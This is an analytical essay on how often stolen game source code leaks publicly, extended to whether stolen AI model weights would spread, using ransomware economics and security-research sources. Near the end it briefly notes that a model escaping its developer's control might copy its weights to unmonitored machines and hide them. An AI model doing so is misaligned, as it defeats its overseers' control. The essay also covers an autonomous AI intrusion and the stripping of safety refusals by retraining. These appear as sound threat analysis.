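Paying a ransom does not reliably end the threat either. Coveware (2026), a company that responds to ransomware attacks, describes the June 2026 theft of customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid the thieves to delete the data, but a separate criminal group turned out to still have samples and the names of the victims.

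### Thefts nobody hears about

Suppose, for illustration, that thieves took source code from 30 other game companies and kept it to themselves, and that nobody reported the thefts. Eight of the ten known thefts would still have ended in public release, but the true rate would be eight of 40, or 20%.

The binomial interval for eight of ten starts at 44%, so it would not include the true rate. Binomial intervals account for chance in drawing a sample, but not for a sample that leaves out most of the thefts that stayed private.

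The number 30 is invented, but the problem is real. Valve seems to have discovered its intruder only when he or his associates began publishing material. If they had kept quiet, *Half-Life 2* might not be on the list. The Twitch theft also became known when the torrent appeared. These are the only two of the five main cases in which the code became public within 90 days, and in both the leak revealed the theft.

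A partial remedy is to count only thefts that came to light before the main release of code. This leaves six of the ten: Nintendo, CD Projekt, Rockstar, Electronic Arts, Riot and the 2014 group. Only Electronic Arts' code was public within 90 days, so the 90-day rate falls from four of ten to one of six. Four of the six eventually had a substantial part of their code published. The confidence intervals are very wide (0.4% to 64% within 90 days, and 22% to 96% eventually), but both rates are lower than for all ten, as expected if leaks draw attention to thefts. This count still omits thefts that the victim never noticed or never disclosed.

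Counting every theft that criminals claim would instead make the publication rate look too low, because the count would include any bluffs, and a thief can't publish code he never had. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) analyses how attackers can use deceptive signals about stolen data to push up a ransom.

### What studies of extortion gangs measure

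Research on ransomware covers far more cases, but it mostly doesn't measure how often stolen files become public. In *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, Müller and Yannikos (2026) collected 27,629 posts by 325 groups from two services that monitor extortion sites. For each post they had the date, the group and the victim, with the victim's country and industry where available. They did not record whether the stolen files were published, so the data can't give a publication rate. Fifteen groups accounted for over half the posts, so any rate based on such sites would largely reflect the behavior of a few groups.

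In *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0’s Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) tracked what happened to individual victims of LockBit, a major ransomware gang. They checked the gang's site every six hours for 532 days and recorded 1,856 victims. Of those listed with a countdown, 8.5% disappeared from it before the gang published their data, which may mean they paid.

The other 91.5% of LockBit's thefts did not necessarily become public. The figures exclude any company that settled before the gang listed it. Some entries marked "published" also had a price, and Pa Pa and colleagues infer that in many of these cases the gang had released only a sample and was withholding the rest for further payment. HelloKitty did much the same with CD Projekt's passwords. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not download LockBit's files, so they could not check how much the gang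 had released.

The insurer Resilience provides a more relevant estimate. It puts the share of stolen data that eventually leaks at 40–50% when the victim refuses to pay and 30–40% even when the victim pays, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*. An insurer can learn of thefts that never reach an extortion site or the news, which should reduce the selection problem.

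CyberMaterial says the figures for companies that paid come from Resilience's own policyholders and include data that was "published or shared". Sharing could mean passing files to another gang, which would count only as restricted circulation for game code. The figures also cover corporate data in general, and customer records attract different people than a famous game's code does.

Eight of ten game thefts ended in public release, and Resilience's figure for companies that refused to pay is well below that. Unreported thefts or fans' demand for game code could explain the gap, but there are too few game cases to separate the two explanations.

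## Why do some thieves post stolen code while others sell it or keep it?

Thieves tend to post stolen game code when they want attention or revenge, or when they have given up on being paid. Those who still hope for money have a reason to keep the code private, as do collectors who enjoy owning something rare. But these reasons usually weaken with time, because few people want to buy game code and more people tend to get copies.

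### What each choice offers

Posting stolen code earns a thief no money, but it gets attention immediately. The Twitch poster made headlines and embarrassed Amazon, and whoever released Nintendo's files in July 2020 insulted a rival collector in the title. A security specialist quoted in IT Pro's *EA hackers steal source code for FIFA, Battlefield game series* said people usually attack games publishers to make cheats or for "underground community kudos", though they may also try to make money. Once the code is posted, the thief can't take it back, and nobody has much reason to pay for it.

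A thief who keeps the code can still post or sell it later, and in the meantime can study it for weaknesses or show it to a few friends. But the code loses value as the company updates the game, and someone else with a copy may publish it first. The files are also evidence if the police search the thief's computer.

Cyberleek, who leaked GTA VI in 2026, found a way to earn money by releasing material a little at a time. Cyberleek collected a fee whenever anyone bought or sold its cryptocurrency token, so it could make money even if the buyers lost theirs. *Cyberleek Has Cashed Out On Their GTA 6 Leaks* (Parreno, 2026) relays a forum user's estimate that Cyberleek had withdrawn $260,000 to $270,000 in these fees by late August. No confirmed sale in the five main cases brought in close to that much. According to a message in one leaked clip, Cyberleek measured fans' support by "Trading volume/price".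 Releasing everything at once would have left fans little reason to keep trading.

### After a refusal

Publishing a company's files after it has refused to pay won't change its decision, so the thief can gain money from publishing only if it frightens later victims into paying. Suppose a gang expects to make 20 more demands of $500,000 each. If publishing one company's files raises the chance that each later victim pays by one percentage point, the gang earns an extra $100,000 on average. A thief with no later victims doesn't earn this extra money and loses any remaining chance of selling the files.

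In 2026, a group called ShinyHunters stole business records from Rockstar. Cyber Daily's *WASTED! GTA developer Rockstar Games confirms hack* (2026) reports that the group listed the company on its extortion site on 11 April alongside Amtrak, Hallmark Cards and others, with the message "Pay or leak". Rockstar refused, and NDTV reports that the group published about 80 million records two days later. If it had not published them, the other companies might have doubted the threat.

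Thieves with a single victim are harder to predict. Electronic Arts' attackers published everything after the company refused to pay, but Riot's are not known to have done the same. The EA hackers may have wanted the credit, or they may have been angry.

Fewer victims now pay to keep stolen data private. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first mass data theft by the gang CL0P, which affected more than 100 organisations. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers a single campaign, but Coveware also describes a general decline. It thinks victims have learned that they can't rely on a promise to delete data. When police took down the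 LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete.

Estimates by the insurer Resilience suggest that paying a ransom lowers the risk of stolen data leaking by about ten percentage points. At that rate, paying the $10 million demanded from Riot would make sense only if a leak would cost the company more than $100 million. The true benefit could be larger or smaller, since companies that pay may have more damaging data or face different gangs. Still, if most companies refuse to pay, more thieves will be left with files that have earned them nothing.

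### Why release a sample?

A threat to publish works only if the company believes the thief has the files and is willing to release them. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), a mathematical model of bargaining between attacker and victim, therefore treats the credibility of the threat separately from the value of the data. It also notes that the attacker's demands and leverage can increase when there are signs that the data is valuable.

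Releasing part of the stolen code shows that the thief took something and is willing to publish it, which makes a threat to release the rest more believable. Screenshots and lists of file names are weaker evidence because a thief can fake them or may have little else. Nick Harris of the cyber-insurance firm Assured told Infosecurity Magazine that some attackers falsely claim to have stolen data in the hope of a quick payment.

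A sample of stolen code has to be convincing without giving away what the thief hopes to sell. CD Projekt's attackers used the code of a free card game. EA's attackers released 1.3 GB of the 780 GB they had taken and said they would "keep posting it" until EA paid, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers begin leaking stolen data after Vice refuses to help them*. Releasing code in instalments gives a company several chances to pay, but each release leaves the thief with less to threaten it with.

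The EA hackers also had trouble getting an answer. They asked reporters at Vice to deliver their demand, and when the reporters declined, the hackers made the demand public. A public demand is harder for a company to ignore, but it also makes it harder for the company to pay without attracting attention.

### Why is stolen game code hard to sell?

Two weeks after the CD Projekt attack, the games writer Shamus (2021) concluded in *Source Code Theft* that the code of *The Witcher 3*, which had supposedly sold for $7 million, would be almost useless to another studio. Players who take games apart would recognise how a game built from it arranged its data in memory. They could also compare the supporting code libraries in the game's folder with the 24 that come with *The Witcher 3*.

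The studio's own staff could also reveal that it was using stolen code. CD Projekt had shown its tools in public videos, so a new employee might recognise them on the first day. Every employee who found out would have to keep the secret, including those who left on bad terms. The studio also couldn't ask the original programmers how the code worked.

Copyright law forbids copying the code. Trade secret law in the United States and the European Union can also apply to a company that knowingly uses stolen information, even if its programmers rewrite every line. An honest studio would have no reason to take these risks when it can license an engine. Shamus gave the example of the Unreal Engine, which cost nothing until a game had made $1 million, and then 5% of further sales. A game would have to make $141 million before those fees reached $7 million, and the studio would get a newer engine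 that many programmers already knew.

Some of his readers disagreed. One suggested that a buyer in China wouldn't have to worry about getting caught, but another replied that such a buyer would give up sales abroad. A third thought a big studio might study the code for ideas, which would be harder to detect than copying. A fourth agreed but thought the price would have to be around $700. That guess is much closer to the few thousand dollars modders reportedly paid for the GTA V code than to the auctioneers' asking prices.

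Shamus suspected that the thieves had invented the sale or had never got the code. Later leaks showed that they did have the code, but not whether the sale was real.

The code of an online game is even less useful on its own. Somebody with the code of *League of Legends* would still lack Riot's servers, its players and the staff who keep changing the game. The law firm Clyde & Co's *EA game source code stolen in hack* calls source code "incredibly valuable to the publisher", but it isn't necessarily valuable to anyone else. This may be why thieves ask the victim for much more than they ask other buyers. Riot's attackers opened the bidding at a tenth of what they had demanded from the company. By the following month the price was reportedly $700,000, according to GosuGamers' *Riot Games hackers sell League of Legends source code*.

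### Cheat makers and collectors

Cheat makers are the most plausible buyers because they already break the rules and can use the code without publishing it. Riot's attackers were after its anti-cheat code, according to HKCERT's *Hackers auction alleged source code for League of Legends*. They later offered an old anti-cheat program separately for half the opening price of the full set.

A typical cheat seller may not be able to afford that. The owner of one cheat site told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the business was just the owner, who also handled customer support, and one developer. Game companies' patches kept breaking the site's cheats, so the business had to keep paying for development. Source code could make that work easier, but it also goes out of date with each patch.

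Bailey's *GTA 5 is effectively open source now* cites Tez2, a longtime member of the Rockstar fan community, as saying that some cheat developers had the GTA V code from 2022 and that Rockstar designed its later anti-cheat measures with this in mind. If Tez2 is right, the public leak in December 2023 gave established cheat makers little they didn't already have. They also had good reason to keep the code private, since a public copy would help their competitors. Code sold to a cheat maker may therefore stay private longer than code sold to someone who hopes to resell it.

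Collectors want files that other people don't have, so they lose the most when those files become public. But a collector who wants recognition has to tell other fans about the files, and those fans may want to see one as proof. This is roughly how the Nintendo files began to spread.

Modders care less about rarity because they want to make things with the code. Bailey reports that they had their own builds of GTA V running within days of the Christmas Eve leak. This is the best evidence that the public files included most of the game's code, although Bailey warns that nearly everything known about the leak comes from contradictory social media posts.

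### Trust among thieves

Criminal forums help strangers trust each other with rules that partly replace contract law. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) studied Exploit, the forum where CD Projekt's code went up for auction. It examined the forum's trade in crypters, which hide malware from antivirus software. Exploit expects its members to trade through guarantors, who hold the buyer's money and settle disputes. Moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rules, and can require a deposit of $500 to $1,500 before reopening them.

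Guarantors work well enough for a product that the buyer can test. A guarantor can check that an archive of source code has arrived and opens, but not that the seller has deleted every other copy. Stolen credit card details have the same problem. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) points out that sellers can sell them to several customers "despite any promises of exclusivity".

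Gallo and colleagues tested how distrust affects trade. They put 392 online participants into small markets, each with three sellers and four buyers, for 20 rounds. Sellers could advertise better goods than they had made, and buyers rated them afterwards. In some markets, the researchers blocked delivery of a random 20% of purchases without telling buyers that the sellers weren't to blame. In the last ten rounds, people in these markets sold 18% fewer goods than people in undisturbed ones. They also achieved a 70% smaller share of the possible gains from trade. Replacing a random 20% of ratings had no effect on that share, perhaps because buyers relied on sellers they had already dealt with.

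Scammers who sold fake copies of the GTA V code may have had a similar effect by making buyers suspicious of every seller. The experiment is only a rough guide, since participants played for points and their goods could not be copied. A real market for stolen code is probably worse, because someone who has broken into one game company usually has one thing to sell and no regular customers to vouch for them.

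### How sharing defeats secrecy

If *n* people have the code and each independently has a probability *q* of posting it in a given year, the chance that none of them posts it that year is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 10%, the chance of release within the year is 10% with one holder and about 65% with ten.

| People with a copy | Each has a 1% chance of posting | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
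|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |

The code is more likely to be posted the longer people hold it, just as it is when more people hold it. If *q* stays at 10% a year, one person holding the code for ten years is as likely to post it as a group of ten holding it for one year.

People who hold stolen code don't decide independently whether to post it, because they often know each other and react to the same events. Suppose that in half of all groups the members are close friends, each with a 1% chance of posting the code within a year, and in the other half they are quarrelsome, each with a 19% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that a group of ten releases the code within a year is about 49% instead of 65%. Many groups are less likely to release the code than the simple formula suggests, and a few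 are much more likely to.

Sharing can also make each person more likely to post. Extra copies make the code harder to sell, so each holder has less to lose by giving it away. Someone who hears that a leak is coming may post first to get the credit. Later recipients may also be less careful than earlier ones, since the thief probably gave the first copies to trusted friends but couldn't control whom those friends shared them with. Because these effects raise the chance of a public leak, the simple formula could underestimate or overestimate it.

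Nobody has measured *q* for stolen game code, and outsiders rarely know *n*. Even the people who have the code may not know *n*. After the GTA V link appeared on Discord, a fan account quoted by TechSpot said the code was spreading in group chats "despite efforts to privatize it again".

### Do arrests, takedown notices and subpoenas help?

An arrest can prevent a release if the thief has the only copy. This may have happened with the GTA VI code, if Kurtaj ever had it. But Clark and Kurtaj both seem to have given files to other people before the police caught them, and those files later became public. ShinyHunters published Rockstar's records five months before GamesRadar+'s *Police arrest "one of the alleged leaders" of group behind Rockstar hack* reported an arrest in September 2026.

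Fear of arrest may still delay a release. Ganix disguised where some of the Nintendo files came from, which suggests he was worried about the consequences of being open about them. Fear could also prompt a release, since a holder who wants to get rid of the evidence might post it anonymously first, though none of the known cases clearly shows this.

The GTA V code came out three days after Kurtaj's hospital order. That timing is the best evidence that punishment provoked a leak, but the order probably affected at most when the code came out.

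Police can't reach every thief. Gallo and colleagues note that many leading cybercriminals live in places where the authorities may not cooperate with foreign police, and that criminal sites often return under new names after a takedown. Gembe, Clark and Kurtaj were all in Germany or Britain, where the police were willing to act. No one is known to have been arrested in the Twitch case.

Takedown notices can't prevent stolen code from first being posted, but they can make it harder to find and keep it off large platforms. *Ransomware IR Model* (2025), a guide to responding to attacks, advises victims to keep checking links that a website has removed, because they sometimes start working again, and to watch for other gangs taking over the stolen data. Take-Two sent notices over the GTA V code, but modders were building the game from it anyway.

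Takedown notices are more effective against people who want to use leaked code openly. A company can't build a business on code that websites will delete, and a modder who puts their name to a project risks more than an anonymous downloader. The notices therefore limit what people can do with leaked code, even though it remains public.

Subpoenas are useful only if they identify someone before that person posts the code. On 21 August 2026, *The GTA 6 Leak Situation Explained* (Ardetto, 2026) was already calling the Cyberleek affair a federal case. The leaks continued anyway, with little sign that the subpoenas had made Cyberleek more cautious.

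Losing money had a more visible effect. When Cyberleek released a scene that gave away part of the story, the total market value of its token fell to $9 million and then to $4.17 million, according to Parreno (2026), in *Cyberleek Has Been Punished For Spoiling A GTA 6 Cutscene*. Fans were apparently selling to discourage more spoilers. About a month before the game's release, GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar wins without doing anything as Cyberleek retreats after meme coin crashes* reported that Cyberleek had announced an end to the leaks. Cyberleek still released the Xbox build in November.

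## Would stolen AI weights spread in the same way?

Stolen AI weights would probably become public less often than stolen game code if governments did most of the stealing. No government is known to have been behind any of the game thefts. If insiders, hobbyists or extortion gangs stole the weights, the weights might leak about as often as game code has, because who steals the files matters more than what kind of files they are.

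### The case for expecting a leak

The argument from games is that stolen AI weights should leak at least as reliably as stolen game code. A thief can easily make a perfect copy of a file. Most thieves want money or recognition, and they usually have to show the file to somebody else to get either. Anyone who gets a copy can publish it, and nobody can take it back. In eight of the ten known thefts of game code, a substantial part of the code eventually became public. Weights are files too, and more people would want a leading AI model than the code of *Gwent*.

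*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, comes close to this view, though it doesn't mention games. It warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and "redistribute an unconstrained version of the model at scale", but it doesn't estimate how often thieves would do so. It also warns that a rival country could use stolen weights to wipe out years of technological advantage. A country with that aim would have little reason to redistribute the weights.

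The argument's weakest assumption is that a thief needs other people. Clark wanted fellow enthusiasts to see what he had found, and HelloKitty wanted customers. A government that steals a model for its own use needs neither an audience nor customers.

### Three models that got out

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and images, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its code repositories. Within days, someone had posted its code and image models on 4chan as a torrent. NovelAI had built those models from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could already download, so people could run them on a home graphics card. As with Twitch, an outsider broke in and someone gave the files away almost immediately.

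The two better-known leaks did not involve a break-in. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect weights, described them in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In early 2023, Meta was giving its LLaMA model to almost anyone who asked, and planned to release it openly, when somebody put it online. A year later, an anonymous user uploaded "miqu", a model from the French company Mistral, to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer and suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

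In both cases, someone with permission to hold the weights published them. The developers had been relaxed about who got copies, and the leakers probably expected little trouble. Nevo did not think either leak was the kind of event his study was about. The leaks are poor evidence of what a thief would do with weights that a company had tried hard to protect, though they show that one recipient can make a model public.

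According to Nevo, the LLaMA leak also showed that training a finished model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once people have the weights, because they can train the refusals away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists simple modifications to a model as one way around its safeguards.

According to the same report, there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. This presumably refers to leading general-purpose models, since the NovelAI case was a theft by any ordinary standard. NovelAI is therefore one clear example of stolen weights becoming public, but it has the same bias as the Twitch case, because a thief who kept the files private might never have been noticed.

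### Incidents that were not thefts of weights

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed a mistake in packaging a release. The leak was much like those in games, except that nobody had to break in, and it did not include any model weights.

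A month later, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, and said it was investigating a claim of access through a contractor's systems. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. But the group could use the model only on machines that others controlled. Anthropic can cut off users like that, but it couldn't cut off someone running the weights on their own hardware.

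US agencies warned in September that six Chinese AI companies had run large campaigns to extract the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, producing an imitation without obtaining the original's weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, so a count of "attacks on weights" based on that list would include these campaigns, though they don't belong in a count of stolen files. The campaigns suggest that a rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing it, which makes theft slightly less worthwhile.

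In *numbat*, an anonymous upload to Hugging Face, burner22 claimed to be posting a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved during training, from an unreleased Anthropic model. The full set was supposed to be 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. The page listed only the first file, about a thousandth of the total, and burner22 promised that the rest were on their way.

The evidence for this is weak. The codename "numbat" had reportedly appeared in the Claude Code leak, so a hoaxer could have found it there. The uploader also pointed out that the files were consistent with one another, but a careful hoaxer could have made them so. Anthropic is not known to have confirmed the claim, though it could check for itself by comparing the numbers in the first file with its own. Until somebody produces the rest of the files and runs the model, the upload is best treated as a rumour, like the missing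 terabytes of Nintendo data.

### Bigger files and fewer machines to run them

The largest version of LLaMA has 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 GB, about the same as the Twitch torrent. RAND estimated in 2024 that leading models already took up terabytes and expected them to keep growing. Over a decent home connection of 100 megabits a second, LLaMA would take about three hours to download, and a file the size of the supposed numbat checkpoint would take a week.

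The size of AI weights mainly hinders the original theft. RAND notes that copying terabytes is easier to spot or stop, and suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A forum post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, adds that such limits would be harder to enforce if developers got the same performance from smaller models. Size matters less after a theft, because a thief who has taken eight terabytes can release them as a torrent and the downloaders share the work of uploading.

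Keeping the torrent available might be harder. Twitch's code took up a little disk space, and people who downloaded it could read it that evening. Few volunteers would keep eight terabytes of weights that their computers can't run. The best home graphics cards have about 32 GB of memory, so it would take more than 60 of them to hold a two-terabyte model. People can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, but only up to a point and usually with some loss of quality. The weights would still count as publicly posted, and anyone with a data centre could use them, but there might not be a crowd of hobbyists to keep them in circulation, as there was for game code.

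Weights are much easier to use without the company's help than game code, which also needs assets, tools and sometimes servers. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only two other things. One is the computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. The other is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its calculations, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. Nevo added that the thief would need some knowledge of machine learning. The thief could then run a model that does nearly everything the original did, without anyone monitoring its use.

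That increases the demand for a public copy, but it also makes a private copy worth having. Stolen game code was often worth little to anyone who couldn't show it off or sell it.

#### What if models become expensive to run?

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which developers improve their models mainly by using more computing for each answer. If training stopped growing and the computing per answer rose a hundredfold, a thief would save the cost of training but still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model. Stealing weights would then be less attractive to anyone who wanted to use them on a large scale.

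Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few tasks done, such as help obtaining a chemical or biological weapon. According to the forum post, though, terrorist groups would probably struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model.

The disagreement is partly about numbers. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a thousand answers of ten thousand tokens each would cost $50. With a hundred times as much computing per answer, they would cost $5,000. A small group might well be able to afford that, even if it paid several times as much because its machines ran less efficiently than a large data centre. Giving the public a million such answers a day would cost $5 million a day. High running costs would therefore discourage people from offering a stolen model as a free service long before they stopped a determined group from using it to answer a short list of questions.

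The cost of running an AI model would not stop anyone from posting its stolen weights. A thief who wants to embarrass a company only has to post the file, and the people who run the model would pay for their own computing.

### What a secret copy is worth

Thieves found few buyers for game code, partly because a studio that used it risked discovery. A buyer of weights could hide them more easily. A government ministry, for example, could run a stolen model on its own machines for years without giving outsiders anything to examine.

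*Why Steal Model Weights?* is a list of motives that Banerjee describes as hastily written. Banerjee thinks other governments might pay $100 million or more for a leading model, but doubts that the weights would be worth that much. Models that anyone can download may be only a couple of months behind. A thief who sold access to the stolen model would have trouble matching the developer's prices, because the developer has more chips and more customers. The weights would also reveal little about how the developer trained the model.

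Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model before its release. Suppose a company has a model that makes its AI research five times faster and uses it only internally. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same amount and might overtake countries ahead of it. If the country published the weights, everyone else would get the same speedup. Among the game thieves' customers, only cheat makers had a comparable reason to keep their copies to themselves.

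This advantage would fade within months or years as other developers caught up. In several game cases, people released the code once its value had faded. But old weights could still be used to do harm. Nevo said that if a model could help someone do something terrible, it would not matter to him that its developer had a better one a few months later.

An extortion gang could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. The developer would have more at stake than a game studio did. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer might therefore be more willing to pay than CD Projekt or Electronic Arts were. But it could not check that the gang had deleted its copies, and a government might forbid the payment. If the developer refused, a gang that wanted to frighten other victims into paying would have the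 same reason to publish as ShinyHunters did.

### Getting caught

Gembe and Clark avoided prison, while Kurtaj spent nearly three years in a secure hospital and then prison before his release in November 2026. Someone who stole a leading model could probably expect harsher treatment, especially if officials thought people might use it to make weapons. Publishing the weights would also start an investigation that might otherwise never happen. Both risks give a private thief a reason to stay quiet, though people who post stolen files on 4chan have not always considered the consequences.

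Insiders have the most to fear from leaking weights. RAND advises companies to give fewer employees access to them, which leaves fewer possible thieves and fewer people for investigators to question if the weights appear online. A company that gave each of its partners a slightly different copy could also tell whose copy had leaked.

Recognising a stolen model is easier than finding out who stole it. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. If another company began offering a suspiciously similar model, the developer could enter the passphrase and check for that response. If the weights were published, the developer could compare them with its own. Neither test works on a model kept on a private network, so a thief who worries about recognition is safest keeping it there.

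Banerjee thinks governments would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, partly because their diplomatic relations would suffer if the world learned of the theft. But Nevo said Russia and China have many hacking groups for which getting caught is "not that terrible" as long as they achieve their goal. If so, a government might keep a stolen model private more to preserve its exclusive use than to avoid embarrassment.

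### Who would be stealing

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can put into an operation. Nevo described them to Rodriguez and Harris roughly as follows.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and people using scripts they found online |
| Professional but opportunistic | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, or serious groups making a low-priority attempt |
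| Crime syndicates and insiders | Often dozens of people | Up to $1 million | Ransomware gangs, or an employee with access |
| Routine state operations | Hundreds of people | Up to $10 million | Most capable governments at their best |
| Top-priority state operations | Perhaps thousands of people | Perhaps $1 billion | The strongest governments, a few times over |

An insider may have no budget, but RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because similar defences work against both. Nevo said attackers in the lower categories usually want money, or do it because it is cool.

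Judging by their resources, Gembe, Clark and Kurtaj would fit in the first two rows, and HelloKitty and Rhysida in the third. The game record therefore has no cases from the last two rows, which matter most for weights. An AI company could in principle stop everybody in the first three rows. It would then suffer fewer thefts, but governments would commit most of those that remained, and a smaller share of the stolen models would become public. Better security could make the record of public leaks look reassuring while the most serious thefts continued unseen.

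By Mehta's account, OpenAI and Anthropic may not have got that far yet.

#### Cheaper attacks

AI itself may help weaker thieves. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The system used a malicious dataset to run code, collected passwords and keys, and spread into several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. Investigators recorded more than 17,000 events. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company reported no theft of weights.

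Hugging Face concluded that such tools make long, patient attacks cheaper. If it is right, people who could once have managed only an amateur attempt may be able to do what used to take a gang. Banerjee thinks such people are very unlikely to get hold of a leading model, and would worry more about governments. Governments may be the greater concern, but an increase in less disciplined thieves could matter a great deal to whether stolen weights become public.

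#### Insiders

Nevo gave an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and their employer is 98% sure of each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one would leak or steal the weights is about 64%. The 98% is invented, and the employees' decisions, like those of people who share stolen game code, aren't really independent. Still, most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a significant danger.

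An employee who stole a model because they believed everybody should have it would be very likely to publish it. But Nevo warned that spies look for people with such beliefs. A recruiter could tell the employee that the weights would go to a group working to make AI free for all. The employee would then hand them over expecting them to be made public, and a foreign government would keep them secret.

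### Why a government might keep quiet

Governments have kept valuable technical secrets for years. Nevo gave the example of differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking codes that academics discovered in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known about the method since the mid-1970s. The US National Security Agency, which already knew of it, had persuaded the company to say nothing. At least two large organisations therefore kept the secret for over a decade, compared with fifteen months for the people who held the GTA V code.

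Files stolen by a state can also stay private. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software. They then chose more than 200 organisations to spy on, including Microsoft, and went undetected for about 14 months. They copied a great deal of information, and according to Nevo nobody outside fully knows what it was. Microsoft said in 2021 that the intruders had downloaded some of its source code, none of which is known to have become public. The attack is a closer precedent than any of the game thefts for what a government would do with stolen weights.

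A government that kept stolen weights could still lose them. RAND points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. But the weights might spread only to other governments, without the public ever getting a copy. From 1985 to 2001, Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst who disagreed with US policy in Central America, passed secrets to Cuba rather than to newspapers.

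A government might also share a stolen model with its own companies. One of them could alter the model and publish it as its own, perhaps without telling its engineers where it came from. A government that steals for money might also behave more like a criminal gang. These are reasons to put the chance of a state release above zero, though nobody has good evidence for a particular figure.

Banerjee adds the model itself to the list of possible thieves. A model trying to escape its developer's control might copy its weights to machines that nobody monitors, and it would have an obvious reason to hide the copy.

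### An illustration with invented numbers

The overall chance that stolen weights become public depends on who steals them and on how likely each kind of thief is to publish. If *s* is a group's share of all thefts and *p* is its chance of publishing, the overall chance is the sum of *s* × *p* over all the groups. Suppose that governments commit 70% of thefts and publish 5% of the time, criminals commit 20% and publish 60% of the time, and hobbyists and insiders commit 10% and publish 80% of the time. Then the chance is

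0.70 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% + 0.10 × 80% = 3.5% + 12% + 8% = 23.5%.

All six inputs are made up, and the point of the exercise is to see which of them matter.

| What changes | Governments | Criminals | Hobbyists and insiders | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70% at 5% | 20% at 60% | 10% at 80% | 23.5% |
| Security keeps most others out | 90% at 5% | 7% at 60% | 3% at 80% | 11% |
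| AI tools help weaker thieves | 40% at 5% | 40% at 60% | 20% at 80% | 42% |
| Thieves resemble those in the game cases | None | 67% at 60% | 33% at 80% | 67% |
| Governments publish more often | 70% at 20% | 20% at 60% | 10% at 80% | 34% |
| Criminals publish half as often | 70% at 5% | 20% at 30% | 10% at 80% | 17.5% |
| Hobbyists and insiders publish half as often | 70% at 5% | 20% at 60% | 10% at 40% | 19.5% |

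The probability of a release depends most on the share of thefts committed by governments. If criminals remain twice as common as hobbyists and insiders, each ten percentage points that shift from governments to the other groups raise that probability by about six points. A release becomes more likely than not only if governments commit less than about 27% of the thefts.

By contrast, halving the chance that criminals publish lowers the total by only six points, even though the game cases are most informative about how criminals behave. The cases contain no information about the governments' share of thefts or the 5%.

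The 5% chance that a government publishes the stolen model also needs a time limit. If it covers all future years, the starting case doesn't change. If there is the same 5% chance every year, the chance that a government publishes within ten years is about 40%, and the overall figure rises to 48%. By then the stolen model would be ten years old, and much better ones might be free to download.
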